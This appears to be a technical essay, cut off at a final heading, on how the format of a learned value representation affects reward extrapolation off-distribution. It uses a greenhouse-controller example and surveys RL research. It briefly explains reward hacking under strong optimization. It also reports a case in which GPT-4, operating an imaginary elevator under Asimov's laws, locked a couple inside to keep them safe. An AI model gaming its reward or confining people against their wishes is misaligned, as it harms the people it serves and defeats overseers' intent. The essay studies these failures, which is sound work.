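# How the Format of a Learned Value Representation Shapes Off-Distribution Behavior

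## What the three formats are and what it means to leave the training distribution

An artificial agent that learns from feedback has to store what counts as a good outcome, and the form it uses is its value representation. Three formats are in common use. The agent can keep a table with a separate score for each situation, it can compute scores with a function whose parameters it adjusts during training, or its designers can write the values down in words and have a language model apply them. The three may agree exactly on every situation that occurs in training and still disagree about situations unlike those the training data covered, which researchers call off-distribution.

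Suppose a grower teaches a greenhouse controller that 16, 18, 20 and 22 degrees Celsius deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the controller learns all four perfectly. It then has to judge 40 degrees, which the grower never mentioned and which would harm most crops. Its judgment will depend on how it stored the four scores and on what it had learned before the grower's lesson.

### States, policies, rewards and values

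The vocabulary for such agents comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a *state*, its current situation, and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives an example in which an agent in state 65 has four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and moves to state 15. Later, back in state 65, it takes the same action but receives 5 units and moves to state 44, because environments are often partly random. In the greenhouse, the state is the temperature, and the actions are to heat, to vent or to wait. For a language model, the state is a prompt together with a response, and a *reward model* has learned from human or AI judgments to score such pairs.

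The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. It may fix one action for each state or give every action a probability.

A *reward function* scores a state, or an action in a state, for how good it is in itself. A *value function* estimates the total reward still to come. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$:

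$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first decision, $r_2$ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference between immediate and long-term reward with a drone that serves users on the ground. Hovering over a crowd earns the most reward now, but a drone with a low battery may do better over time by leaving to recharge.

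The grower's four scores are rewards. Suppose the controller can warm the house by two degrees an hour, stops at 22, and discounts future rewards with $\gamma = 0.9$. At 22 degrees it collects 4 every hour from then on, so the value is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. At 16 degrees it collects 1, then 2, then 3, then 4 every hour after that, so the value is 34.39. The reward at 16 degrees is therefore a quarter of the reward at 22, but the value at 16 is 86 percent of the value at 22.

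This matters when conditions change, because a value function depends on how the heater behaves. If the heater breaks and the house stays at 16 degrees, the true value there drops from 34.39 to 10, while the reward stays at 1. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which covers methods that infer a reward function from observed behavior, describes this as an advantage of learning rewards, because a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while a reward function carries over and simply needs extending to any new states. But extending it to a new state, such as 40 degrees, is not simple. There is also no guarantee that a reward function learned under one set of dynamics will be accurate under another, even when the two are nearly the same, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves.

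### What each format makes of 40 degrees

A *tabular representation* stores a separate number for each state and shares nothing between states. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* that it fails "by design" to support generalization. For 40 degrees, the greenhouse table returns whatever number the programmer put in the empty rows. If that number is 0, it is lower than every score the grower gave, and the controller avoids 40 degrees. Some programmers instead start every row at a high number, such as 10, to make the agent explore. The controller then prefers 40 degrees to any temperature the grower scored. Poole and Mackworth warn in the textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* that such an agent can keep rating actions as good for a long time without real evidence.

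Neither default depends on temperature, so the table with zeros gives 40 degrees a sensible-looking value only by luck. It also gives 19 degrees a 0, which ranks it below 16 degrees, though any grower would rate it between 18 and 20.

A *parametric representation* scores any state from its features, using learned parameters that all states share. The simplest kind is linear, a sum of features $\phi(s)$ weighted by parameters $\theta$, which Buffet and colleagues write as $v_\theta(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. If the greenhouse controller has two features, the constant 1 and the temperature $x$, then the weights −7 and 0.5 reproduce all four scores, and the formula is $(x - 14)/2$. At 40 degrees it returns 13, more than three times the best score the grower ever gave. A neural network learns its own features, in layers of nonlinear units, but it also shares parameters between states.

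Because of that sharing, updating the score for one state changes the scores for others. Suppose the grower specifies that the score for 22 degrees should be 5 instead of 4, and the controller takes one step of gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting parameters to reduce an error) with a learning rate of 0.001. The score at 22 degrees rises by 0.485, and the score at 40 degrees rises by 0.881, even though the grower gave no information about 40 degrees. In a table, only the row for 22 degrees would have changed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the "generalization dilemma". Interference between states can spoil good estimates, but it can also speed up learning when the states are alike.

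The straight line is one of many functions that fit the four trained scores. Subtracting $0.0001(x-16)(x-18)(x-20)(x-22)$ from it leaves those scores unchanged but lowers the score at 40 degrees from 13 to about −6. Theorems on extrapolation concern which of these functions a given training procedure produces.

A *language-based representation* states the values in words, as a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), a set of principles or a constitution. A language model, the *interpreter*, applies those words to a case. "Keep the plants healthy" fits the grower's four scores, and an interpreter with knowledge of plants will give 40 degrees a low score. "Warmer is better" fits the four scores equally well but gives 40 degrees the highest score of all. The score at 40 degrees therefore depends heavily on the choice of sentence. It also depends on the interpreter, because one with no knowledge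 of plants could not derive a score from the sentence about health.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, write a judgment as $J(s, T(C))$, where the rules $C$ bear on a situation $s$ only through an interpretive strategy $T$. To see how much strategies vary, they asked five language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented from the rest in more than half of the conversations. One dissenter was enough to count as disagreement, which is a lenient threshold, but the conversations were a random sample of everyday ones. Instructions on how to read a rule, such as narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement on the five most contested rules.

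Their example of a strange case is an imaginary elevator that GPT-4 operated under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. The prompt described a city in lockdown during a deadly epidemic and a couple who wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked the couple in the elevator to keep them safe. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes to narrow this latitude by attaching human decisions about varied cases to the principles, much as courts build up precedent. A grower could add to "keep the plants healthy" a note that the seedlings died at 38 degrees. That would probably settle the case of 40 degrees, but the grower would then be relying partly on a labeled example, which is what the other two formats learn from.

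### Where the formats overlap

The formats overlap. Buffet and colleagues show that a table is a special case of a linear model in which each state has its own parameter and its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. A greenhouse model with features for only the four trained temperatures returns 0 at 40 degrees because all four features are 0 there. A table and a straight line differ in the degree to which their states share parameters, and it is easy to build designs in between. For example, a controller with one row for "below 20 degrees" and another for "20 and above" would score 40 degrees at 3.5, the average of the scores at 20 and 22.

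Written values overlap with parametric ones too. The interpreter is a neural network, so a sentence and its interpreter together form a function with learned parameters that takes the sentence as part of its input. Developers can also train written values into a model's parameters. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training on written principles, a language model critiques answers against a principle, revises them, and judges which of two answers follows a principle better. The developers then train a model on the revisions and judgments. After training, the model can act on the principles without the text in its input.

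This makes it hard to compare formats fairly. The straight line was fitted to four scores, while the interpreter of "keep the plants healthy" had already learned a good deal about horticulture in *pretraining*, the initial training on a very large body of text. If the interpreter does better at 40 degrees, that may be entirely due to its knowledge of horticulture, not to its values being given in words. A network with the same pretraining might have done just as well after further training on the four scores. Format and pretraining tend to change together, and a comparison in which both change can't show which one mattered.

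The worry applies to reward models in practice, because developers usually build them from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Gemma language models and the others on Llama models. Each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among the ten top-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five about bonds with others, such as "Love", and none about individual freedom and achievement. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 about bonds and 2.33 about freedom and achievement.

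Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both families, with identical preference data and settings, and the difference appeared again. They traced it to the word probabilities of the pretrained models. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the effect was of medium size, but the format and data were the same, which leaves the base model as the explanation. The five-model panel of He and colleagues is similar evidence for written rules, since the verdicts varied with the model while the wording stayed fixed. A clean test of format would therefore hold the base model and training data constant and change only how the values are stored.

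### Two ways to leave the training distribution

An agent can end up off-distribution because the world changed around it or because its own choices took it there.

Shift from outside is the more familiar case. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction algorithm that learned from summer data and then meets snowy roads. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change, which in the greenhouse might mean the states in which the agent starts (a heat wave), what it observes (a faulty thermometer), how its actions are carried out (a sticking vent), how the environment responds (new glazing), and what earns reward (a new crop). Across published benchmarks and their own grid-world experiments,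 Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods varied with what had changed and that no single method did best throughout, so good behavior in a heat wave is weak evidence about behavior after a change of crop.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change, from *concept shift*, in which the right label for the same input changes. The heat wave's reading of 40 degrees is covariate shift. Switching to a crop that dislikes warmth is concept shift, because 22 degrees no longer deserves a 4. The table and the straight line will both keep returning 4 for 22 degrees until someone retrains them. "Keep the plants healthy" may still work after the switch if the interpreter learns which crop is now being grown.

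Shift that the agent causes is another matter. Krueger and colleagues call it auto-induced, and they stress that it is not bad in itself; a controller that warms a cold greenhouse is doing its job. The trouble comes when the stored values are reliable only near the starting point. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this happens with language models. The reward model learns from responses that the starting policy wrote, and then has to score the responses of a policy that moves further away as training goes on. (Usage varies here. Wibowo and colleagues would not count this as distributional shift, because only ordinary learning has altered the policy.)

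Developers commonly train a policy to gain reward while penalizing its KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the size of this movement follows from "exponential tilting", in which the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by an exponential of its reward $r$.

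Suppose the greenhouse's starting policy chooses 40 degrees one time in a thousand and divides the rest evenly among the four trained temperatures. Multiplying its probabilities by $e^{r/2}$, using the straight line's scores, raises the share of 40 degrees to 14 percent. Multiplying by $e^{r}$, which corresponds to a weaker penalty, raises it to 95 percent. If the table's score of 0 for 40 degrees replaces the straight line's 13, multiplying by $e^{r}$ lowers the share to less than one in ten thousand.

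Optimization therefore leads the controller toward states it scores too high and away from states it scores too low, whereas a heat wave brings it to 40 degrees regardless of the score it has stored. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that the more strongly developers optimize a policy, the more it may produce responses unlike the ones that people labeled. When those responses score well but fail the intended purpose, researchers call this *reward hacking*.

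Researchers measure the damage differently depending on what they study. For a reward model on its own, the usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. The straight line ranks all six pairs of trained temperatures correctly, but when 40 degrees, the worst of the five for the plants, is included, it gets four of the ten pairs wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a reward model's generalization gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on the training responses and on the optimized policy's responses. For an agent that acts in an environment, researchers report the reward it obtained or how often it succeeded. For a language model with written values, they count how often it misbehaves.

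You can't calculate one of these measures from another. If the greenhouse can never get warmer than 22 degrees, a controller that relies on the straight line has a ranking accuracy of 60 percent on the five temperatures and loses no reward. With a stronger heater, its ranking accuracy is still 60 percent, but it heats the greenhouse to 40 degrees and loses reward.

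## Theory: what each format assigns to a state it was never trained on

### Tables keep their starting values

A controller with a strong heater will act on whatever score it holds for 40 degrees, whether or not any evidence supports that score. For a table, the theory of where the score comes from is short. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action there. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm makes the update

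$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each update changes only the entry for $s$ and $a$, so an entry for a state the agent never visits keeps its initial value throughout training.

That initial number still affects behavior. Suppose the controller is at 22 degrees, where it earns 4 an hour, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$, and always takes the action with the highest entry. It can wait, or it can heat the house to 24 degrees, where it has never been. If every entry starts at 0 and the controller happens to wait first, the entry for waiting rises to 2, the entry for heating stays at 0, and the controller waits forever. Now suppose every entry starts at 50, which is more than the true value of staying at 22 degrees, 40. Waiting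 once lowers its entry to 49.5, so heating now has the higher entry, and the controller moves to 24 degrees, where every entry is still 50. It keeps trying new actions, and may heat the house to 40 degrees, until experience has lowered the entries.

*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler case of the first outcome. An agent has two actions, worth 0.1 and 1, and both entries start at 0. It picks one at random, sees its entry rise, and repeats that action forever, so it has an even chance of getting only a tenth of the available reward. Rashid and colleagues call the starting value of 0 pessimistic because it is the lowest value possible when rewards are never negative.

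Researchers have long used high starting values to encourage exploration. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes how they draw an agent toward rarely visited states, and cites a proof that Q-learning reaches a near-optimal solution if the values are high enough. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), several standard exploration methods did much worse when their table entries started at −10, mostly because the agents settled early on small "distracting" coins. But a low default does not always stop an agent from exploring. The paper's own method, which learns a second function alongside the table, did better with −10 than with a high default.

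Programmers can't simply carry a high default over to a neural network, because a default survives training only where states share no parameters. Rashid and colleagues set ten networks to output 3 everywhere and then trained them on a few data points. Away from those points, the outputs moved away from 3 and differed dramatically between networks. Their remedy was, in effect, to attach a table of counts to the network. They added a bonus of $C/(N+1)^M$ to its estimate, where $N$ counts how often the agent has tried that action in that state and $C$ and $M$ are constants. An untried action gets the full $C$, and the bonus shrinks each time the agent tries it.

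### Linear models and effective dimension

In a linear model fitted by least squares, the score of any state, seen or unseen, is a weighted sum of the training scores, and the weights depend only on the features. For the greenhouse model with two features, the constant 1 and the temperature, the score at 40 degrees works out as

$$v(40) = -2.9\,y_{16} - 0.8\,y_{18} + 1.3\,y_{20} + 3.4\,y_{22}$$

With the grower's scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives a score of 13 for 40 degrees. That score is sensitive to errors in the training scores. An error of one point at 22 degrees moves it by 3.4 points. In a table, the weights on all four training scores would be 0.

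Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this kind of sharing with a single number, the *effective dimension*. Let $S$ be the number of states and $\Phi$ the matrix that lists each state's features in a row. Let $P_\Phi$ be the projection onto the value functions that those features can express, and $e_i$ the vector with 1 for state $i$ and 0 for every other state. Then

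$$d_{\text{eff}}(\Phi) = S \max_i \lVert P_\Phi e_i \rVert^2$$

If the training data contain every state once, the squared length is the weight that a state's own score carries in its fitted value. In a table this weight is 1, because the scores of neighboring states don't contribute, and the effective dimension is $S$, the highest possible. In the two-feature model on the four temperatures, the fitted value at 16 degrees is $0.7y_{16} + 0.4y_{18} + 0.1y_{20} - 0.2y_{22}$. The own-score weights are 0.7 at the two end temperatures and 0.3 at the two middle ones, so the effective dimension is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, compared with 4 for the table.

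That difference is small, but it grows quickly: with 100 evenly spaced temperatures, the two-feature model has an effective dimension of 3.94 and the table has 100. The number of features is a poor guide to effective dimension. A single feature has an effective dimension of 1 if it equals 1 in every state, but $S$ if it equals 1 in one state and 0 in all others.

Le Lan and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the fitted values that holds with probability $1-\delta$ once the number of samples reaches $8\,d_{\text{eff}}\log(6k/\delta)$, where $k$ is the number of features. For 100 temperatures and 95 percent confidence, that is about 173 samples for the two-feature model and about 7,500 for the table. Fewer samples may be enough, since the constants are generous. The bound also includes the gap between the true values and the best fit the features can express. That gap is zero for a table,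 but it is large for a straight line whenever the true values rise to an optimum and then fall, as they do for most crops.

The theorem assumes that the training states are a random sample of the same states over which it averages the error, so it covers states that the sample happened to miss but not states that could never have been sampled. If the grower only samples between 16 and 22 degrees, a low effective dimension means that the model will extend its scores to 40 degrees, but the theorem does not guarantee that those scores will be correct.

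Within those limits, the measure seems to track performance. Le Lan and colleagues estimated it for the last hidden layer of five deep reinforcement-learning agents on 60 Atari games, and the lower an agent's effective dimension, the higher it scored. Adding a training term meant to lower the effective dimension raised one agent's returns across a set of 17 games. But the term also kept the features from collapsing onto one another, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

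### Neural networks that continue the trend

A neural network learns its own features, so the weight its prediction gives each training score is much harder to write down. Theorists therefore study the *neural tangent kernel* limit, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random parameters and learns in infinitesimally small steps. In that limit, the expected prediction is again a weighted sum of the training scores.

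Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, used this limit to study networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Pick any direction $v$ and move out from the origin to the point $tv$. Their first theorem states that for a two-layer network trained with squared error, as $t$ grows,

$$f(tv + hv) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h$$

for every $h > 0$, where $\beta_v$ is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. In other words, the function becomes a straight line along each direction, and its slope approaches the final value at a rate of $1/t$. Any ReLU network must become linear eventually, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces, so the real news is the speed. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions almost perfectly as soon as the inputs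 left the training range.

A second theorem shows that if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin, the network learns the true function everywhere as the data accumulate. If the data miss some directions, it may not. Xu and colleagues mention image collections in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features never occur.

The greenhouse data can meet the condition on directions if the grower records temperatures as deviations from 19 degrees and scores as deviations from 2.5. The inputs are then −3, −1, 1 and 3, which lie on both sides of zero, and a lemma of Xu and colleagues implies that the idealized network will learn exactly the straight line. It will give 40 degrees a score of 13. That score is wrong because the lemma guarantees correct extrapolation only when the true relationship is linear, and the plants' response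 to temperature is not.

### Neural networks that fall back to the average

Experiments on images and text point the other way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches of objects, and reviews by different customers. The stranger the inputs, the closer the predictions came to a single constant, which Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution:

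$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

This is the best guess from the training labels $y_i$ without seeing the input. Under squared error, it is the average label, so a greenhouse network that behaved this way would give 40 degrees a score of 2.5.

Kang and colleagues argue that this happens because training tunes each layer's weights to the few directions that familiar inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until little remains except the constants the network adds. In trained networks, those constants together produce an output close to the best constant guess. Kang and colleagues support this explanation with measurements and with proofs for a simplified network.

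Predictions did not always revert to the constant. Digit images altered to fool the network made the signal grow instead of shrink, and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces reverted to the constant when the pictures were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

### Why the two results do not contradict each other

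The two results needn't conflict, even though a prediction can't both follow a straight line forever and settle at the average, because the two groups moved their inputs away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues make the input ever larger in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues mostly change what an image looks like, for example by turning a digit on its side, while its pixels stay in much the same range. Their proofs also assume inputs of length at most 1.

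Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) point out in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that when inputs have very many dimensions, most pairs of training examples are nearly perpendicular. Their condition for runaway predictions then rarely holds, and the kernel is almost constant for inputs of moderate size. This applies to images, which have thousands of dimensions, but not to the greenhouse example, which has one.

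Architecture is the third candidate, and the evidence for it is mixed. Layer normalization rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek and colleagues prove, again for infinitely wide networks, that one normalization step anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the training data. Without it, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit. In a test with real proteins, networks trained on small proteins predicted a structural property of larger ones. Those with layer normalization explained about 50 percent of the variance and those without it 31 percent, though the two performed almost equally on small proteins. But normalization can't be the full explanation, because Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking signals in networks with and without it.

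Whether a learned reward continues the straight line or reverts to the average makes a large difference to the policy. With the straight line's score of 13, multiplying the starting policy's probabilities by $e^r$ raised the share of 40 degrees from 0.1 percent to 95 percent. With the average score of 2.5, the same step lowers it to about 0.06 percent, because 22 degrees has a higher score of 4. Reverting to the average therefore protects an agent only if it has good familiar options. A controller forced to choose between 16 and 40 degrees would still pick 40, because 40 scores 2.5 and 16 scores 1.

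Kang and colleagues show how a designer can use the effect. They trained a network to predict the reward for naming the object in a picture, with 1 for the right name among ten, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The average reward for any given name is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that falls back to its averages declines. The network declined more often as the pictures got noisier. A neural network trained as an ordinary classifier, to predict the right name instead of the reward, almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training data.

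It is unclear how far this carries over to optimization. A policy trained against a reward model in effect searches for inputs with high scores, and those inputs may be more like the deliberately altered digits, where reversion failed, than like random noise.

Reward models for language add another complication because they start from a pretrained model. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models built on Llama 2 to score answers to factual questions, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. They used two training sets. In both, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct, but for questions beyond the pretrained model's knowledge, one set contained only correct answers and the other only incorrect ones. On new unfamiliar questions, the scores of the model trained on the first set drifted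 toward 1, and those of the model trained on the second drifted toward 0.

So the fallback was the typical reward among the training examples that were obscure to the model, which need not be the average over all training examples. This seems similar to the table's initial value, since whoever labels the obscure examples sets the default. Both cases used the same format and the same pretrained model, yet changing the labels on some examples moved the default from one extreme to the other, which bears on whether format or data drives behavior.

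### Exactness

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that continuing the last line and falling back to the average are the same shortfall, because the network does not compute the process that generated the data in either case. They propose that a system generalizes outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses is "structurally equivalent" to that process, meaning that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the process on every possible input.

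The simplest example is $x^2$, learned from inputs between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network continues at a slope of about 6, so at $x = 6$ it returns roughly 27 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Networks of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, grew linearly on both sides. One of them returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the correct value is 40,000.

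On this account, a network extrapolates correctly only if it can represent the true function and the training data are enough to identify it. Suppose the true greenhouse score rises linearly up to 26 degrees and falls linearly after that. A ReLU network can represent this function exactly. But data from 16 to 22 degrees all fall on the rising line, so nothing in them would lead the network to learn a bend at 26.

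Rocha and colleagues argue for the criterion from cases rather than proving it. The criterion also requires exact values, which may be right for predicting the size of a reward but is too strict for choosing between actions. To stay away from 40 degrees, the controller only has to score it below the alternatives, and −6 would work as well as −600.

Rocha and colleagues tested whether a system can notice that a state is unfamiliar and decline to judge it, using the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, trained close to the origin and queried further out. Because the function repeats itself, the training data determine the answers to 56.3 percent of the distant queries for anyone who knows the rule. A search over formulas found the rule and answered those queries almost perfectly. An ensemble of neural networks failed on them, and a detector based on distance from the training data rated them as more suspect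 than the queries that the data left undetermined. The search had an advantage because its building blocks included the sine function; without sine, it returned wrong formulas. The detector's failure does not depend on that advantage, and it suggests that distance alone is a poor sign of which judgments to distrust.

Rocha and colleagues also consider falling back to an average more dangerous in some respects than extrapolating a line without bound, because a plausible average score arouses less suspicion. That is a fair point when people read the scores, but in the greenhouse numbers, the unbounded line appears more dangerous when a policy optimizes them.

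### Written values extrapolate as their interpreter does

With written values, the verdict on a new state comes from the interpreter. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward from a rubric as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $c_k$ a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the score that a judge gives for that criterion. The judge is usually a language model. The weights and the addition work the same way in every state, so anything that goes wrong in an unfamiliar one goes wrong in the choice of criteria or in $s$.

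Suppose the grower's rubric gives a weight of 3 to "the plants are healthy" and 1 to "the house is warm", and the interpreter scores each criterion from 0 to 1. At 22 degrees it gives 1 and 0.6, for a total of 3.6. At 40 degrees, an interpreter with accurate information about plants gives 0 and 1, for a total of 1. An interpreter that wrongly treats heat as good for plants gives 1 and 1 under the same rubric, for a total of 4, so 40 degrees scores higher than 22. The total can never exceed 4, so this rubric can't produce the straight line's 13, but a programmer could get the same protection by capping a linear model's output.

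A rule that Rocha and colleagues developed for network architectures also fits here. A computed quantity inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it, and of no others. An interpreter is one of these components. If the grower had written "the temperature is below 30 degrees", ordinary code could check the criterion instead, and it would apply at 40 or 400 degrees exactly as written. But it would be wrong for a crop that thrives at 32 degrees, and the grower would have had to think about heat in advance.

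The closest evidence on how an interpreter would handle a case beyond its knowledge again comes from the language-model experiments of Kang and colleagues, who also fine-tuned Llama 2 (trained it further) on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The model still favored the right answers to familiar questions, but on new unfamiliar ones it drifted toward an even split between B and C. An interpreter fine-tuned on human verdicts might likewise drift toward whichever verdict usually went with the training cases it had not understood. This is a conjecture, because the experiments tested factual questions and not the application of principles.

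Shan and Shao also propose treating a constitution as a *prior* over criteria, $P(\mathcal{R})$, which is a probability distribution over the standards that might apply to a response before the prompt is known. A rubric for a particular prompt is then a draw from the conditional distribution $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$. If developers apply the same fixed principles to every prompt, the distribution puts all its weight on one set of criteria. Other systems have a language model write new criteria for each prompt. In a heat wave, such a model might turn "keep the plants healthy" into "the leaves do not wilt" and "the soil stays moist". These systems use fitted components both to write the criteria and to apply them.

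Taken literally, a prior would assign a probability to each sentence and so determine how much each one counts toward the score at 40 degrees. If "keep the plants healthy" has a probability of 0.9 and "warmer is better" has 0.1, the odds stay at nine to one after training, because both sentences agree with all four of the grower's scores. If the first sentence implies a score of 0 at 40 degrees and the second implies 13, the expected score is 1.3. A table's default is also chosen before training, but it is the same number for every untrained state. A prior over sentences can produce different scores at different temperatures, because each sentence can imply different scores. The same prior that gives a score of 1.3 at 40 degrees gives 2.5 at 19 degrees if both sentences imply 2.5 there.

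Real systems are much looser than this. Developers write down principles but rarely assign them probabilities. Shan and Shao's scheme conditions on the prompt, which describes the case but gives no evidence about which values are correct. They present the scheme as a common notation and say that many of the methods it covers do not perform exact Bayesian updating.

There appears to be no theorem for written values comparable to the results of Le Lan, Xu or Ziomek and their colleagues, and it is not obvious what one would look like. Xu and colleagues can say how far an input lies from the training data because they move it along a line from the origin. There is no such distance for a principle paired with an unfamiliar case, and the reference point would have to be the pretraining text, which runs to trillions of words. A theorem about the interpreter as a neural network might show that its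 scores stay within bounds, which a scale from 0 to 1 already ensures. The grower needs to know whether the interpreter will rank 40 degrees below 22, and for now the only way to find out is to query it.

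## Theory: what the training data leaves undecided, whatever the format

The formats give different answers at 40 degrees because the grower's four scores do not determine the answer there, and more data of the same kind might not either. The clearest results on this come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward function by watching an expert act. Even if the learner can watch forever, infinitely many reward functions explain the expert's behavior perfectly.

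### Different rewards, same behavior

Many of these reward functions arise from *potential shaping*. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. Along a path, these gains and losses cancel until only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, provided that the final potential is zero or discounting makes it negligible. Every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

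A simple task has three states, A, B and C. In A the agent can "go", which leads to B, or "wait", which keeps it in A. In B, "go" leads to C, where the task ends. Only entering C gives a reward, which is 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return from choosing "go" twice from A is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Adding potentials of 0, 5 and 0 to A, B and C changes the reward for the first "go" to 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the reward for the second to 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4. The return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, and waiting in A still gives a reward of 0.

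Then someone swaps the two controls in A, so that "go" keeps the agent there and "wait" leads to B. An agent that stored the shaped reward as a formula that includes the next state calculates that "go" in A now earns 0, so it chooses "wait" first and reaches C. An agent that stored 4.5 as the reward for "go" in A chooses "go" forever and never reaches C, because it collects 4.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45.

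Both agents had the same training data, so the format made this error possible, though not inevitable. If the second agent had happened to learn the original reward, it would have stored 0 for "go in A" and 1 for "go in B", and would have reached C. Recording the next state does not always prevent the error either. In a table, the row for "go in A, arrive in A" received no data during training, so it still holds whatever default the programmer chose. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can restrict the learned reward to a function of the state alone, in an attempt to keep out this kind of shaping.

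*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplying every reward by a positive constant, and redistributing reward among an action's possible results without changing the average. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, with rewards of 1 and 3. Swapping the rewards leaves the average at 2. But if the first state later becomes nine times as likely as the second, the original rewards average 1.2 and the swapped ones 2.8. The reward for a transition that never occurs in training can be anything.

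So none of the three standard models of how experts choose can guarantee a reward function that gives the right optimal policies under arbitrary new dynamics or an arbitrary new discount factor, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the expert. Changing where the agent starts is harmless, but only because Skalse and Abate assume that every state was already reachable, so the result doesn't cover a first visit to 40 degrees. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later proved that even small changes in dynamics are not guaranteed to do little damage, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected.

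### Watching experts in several environments

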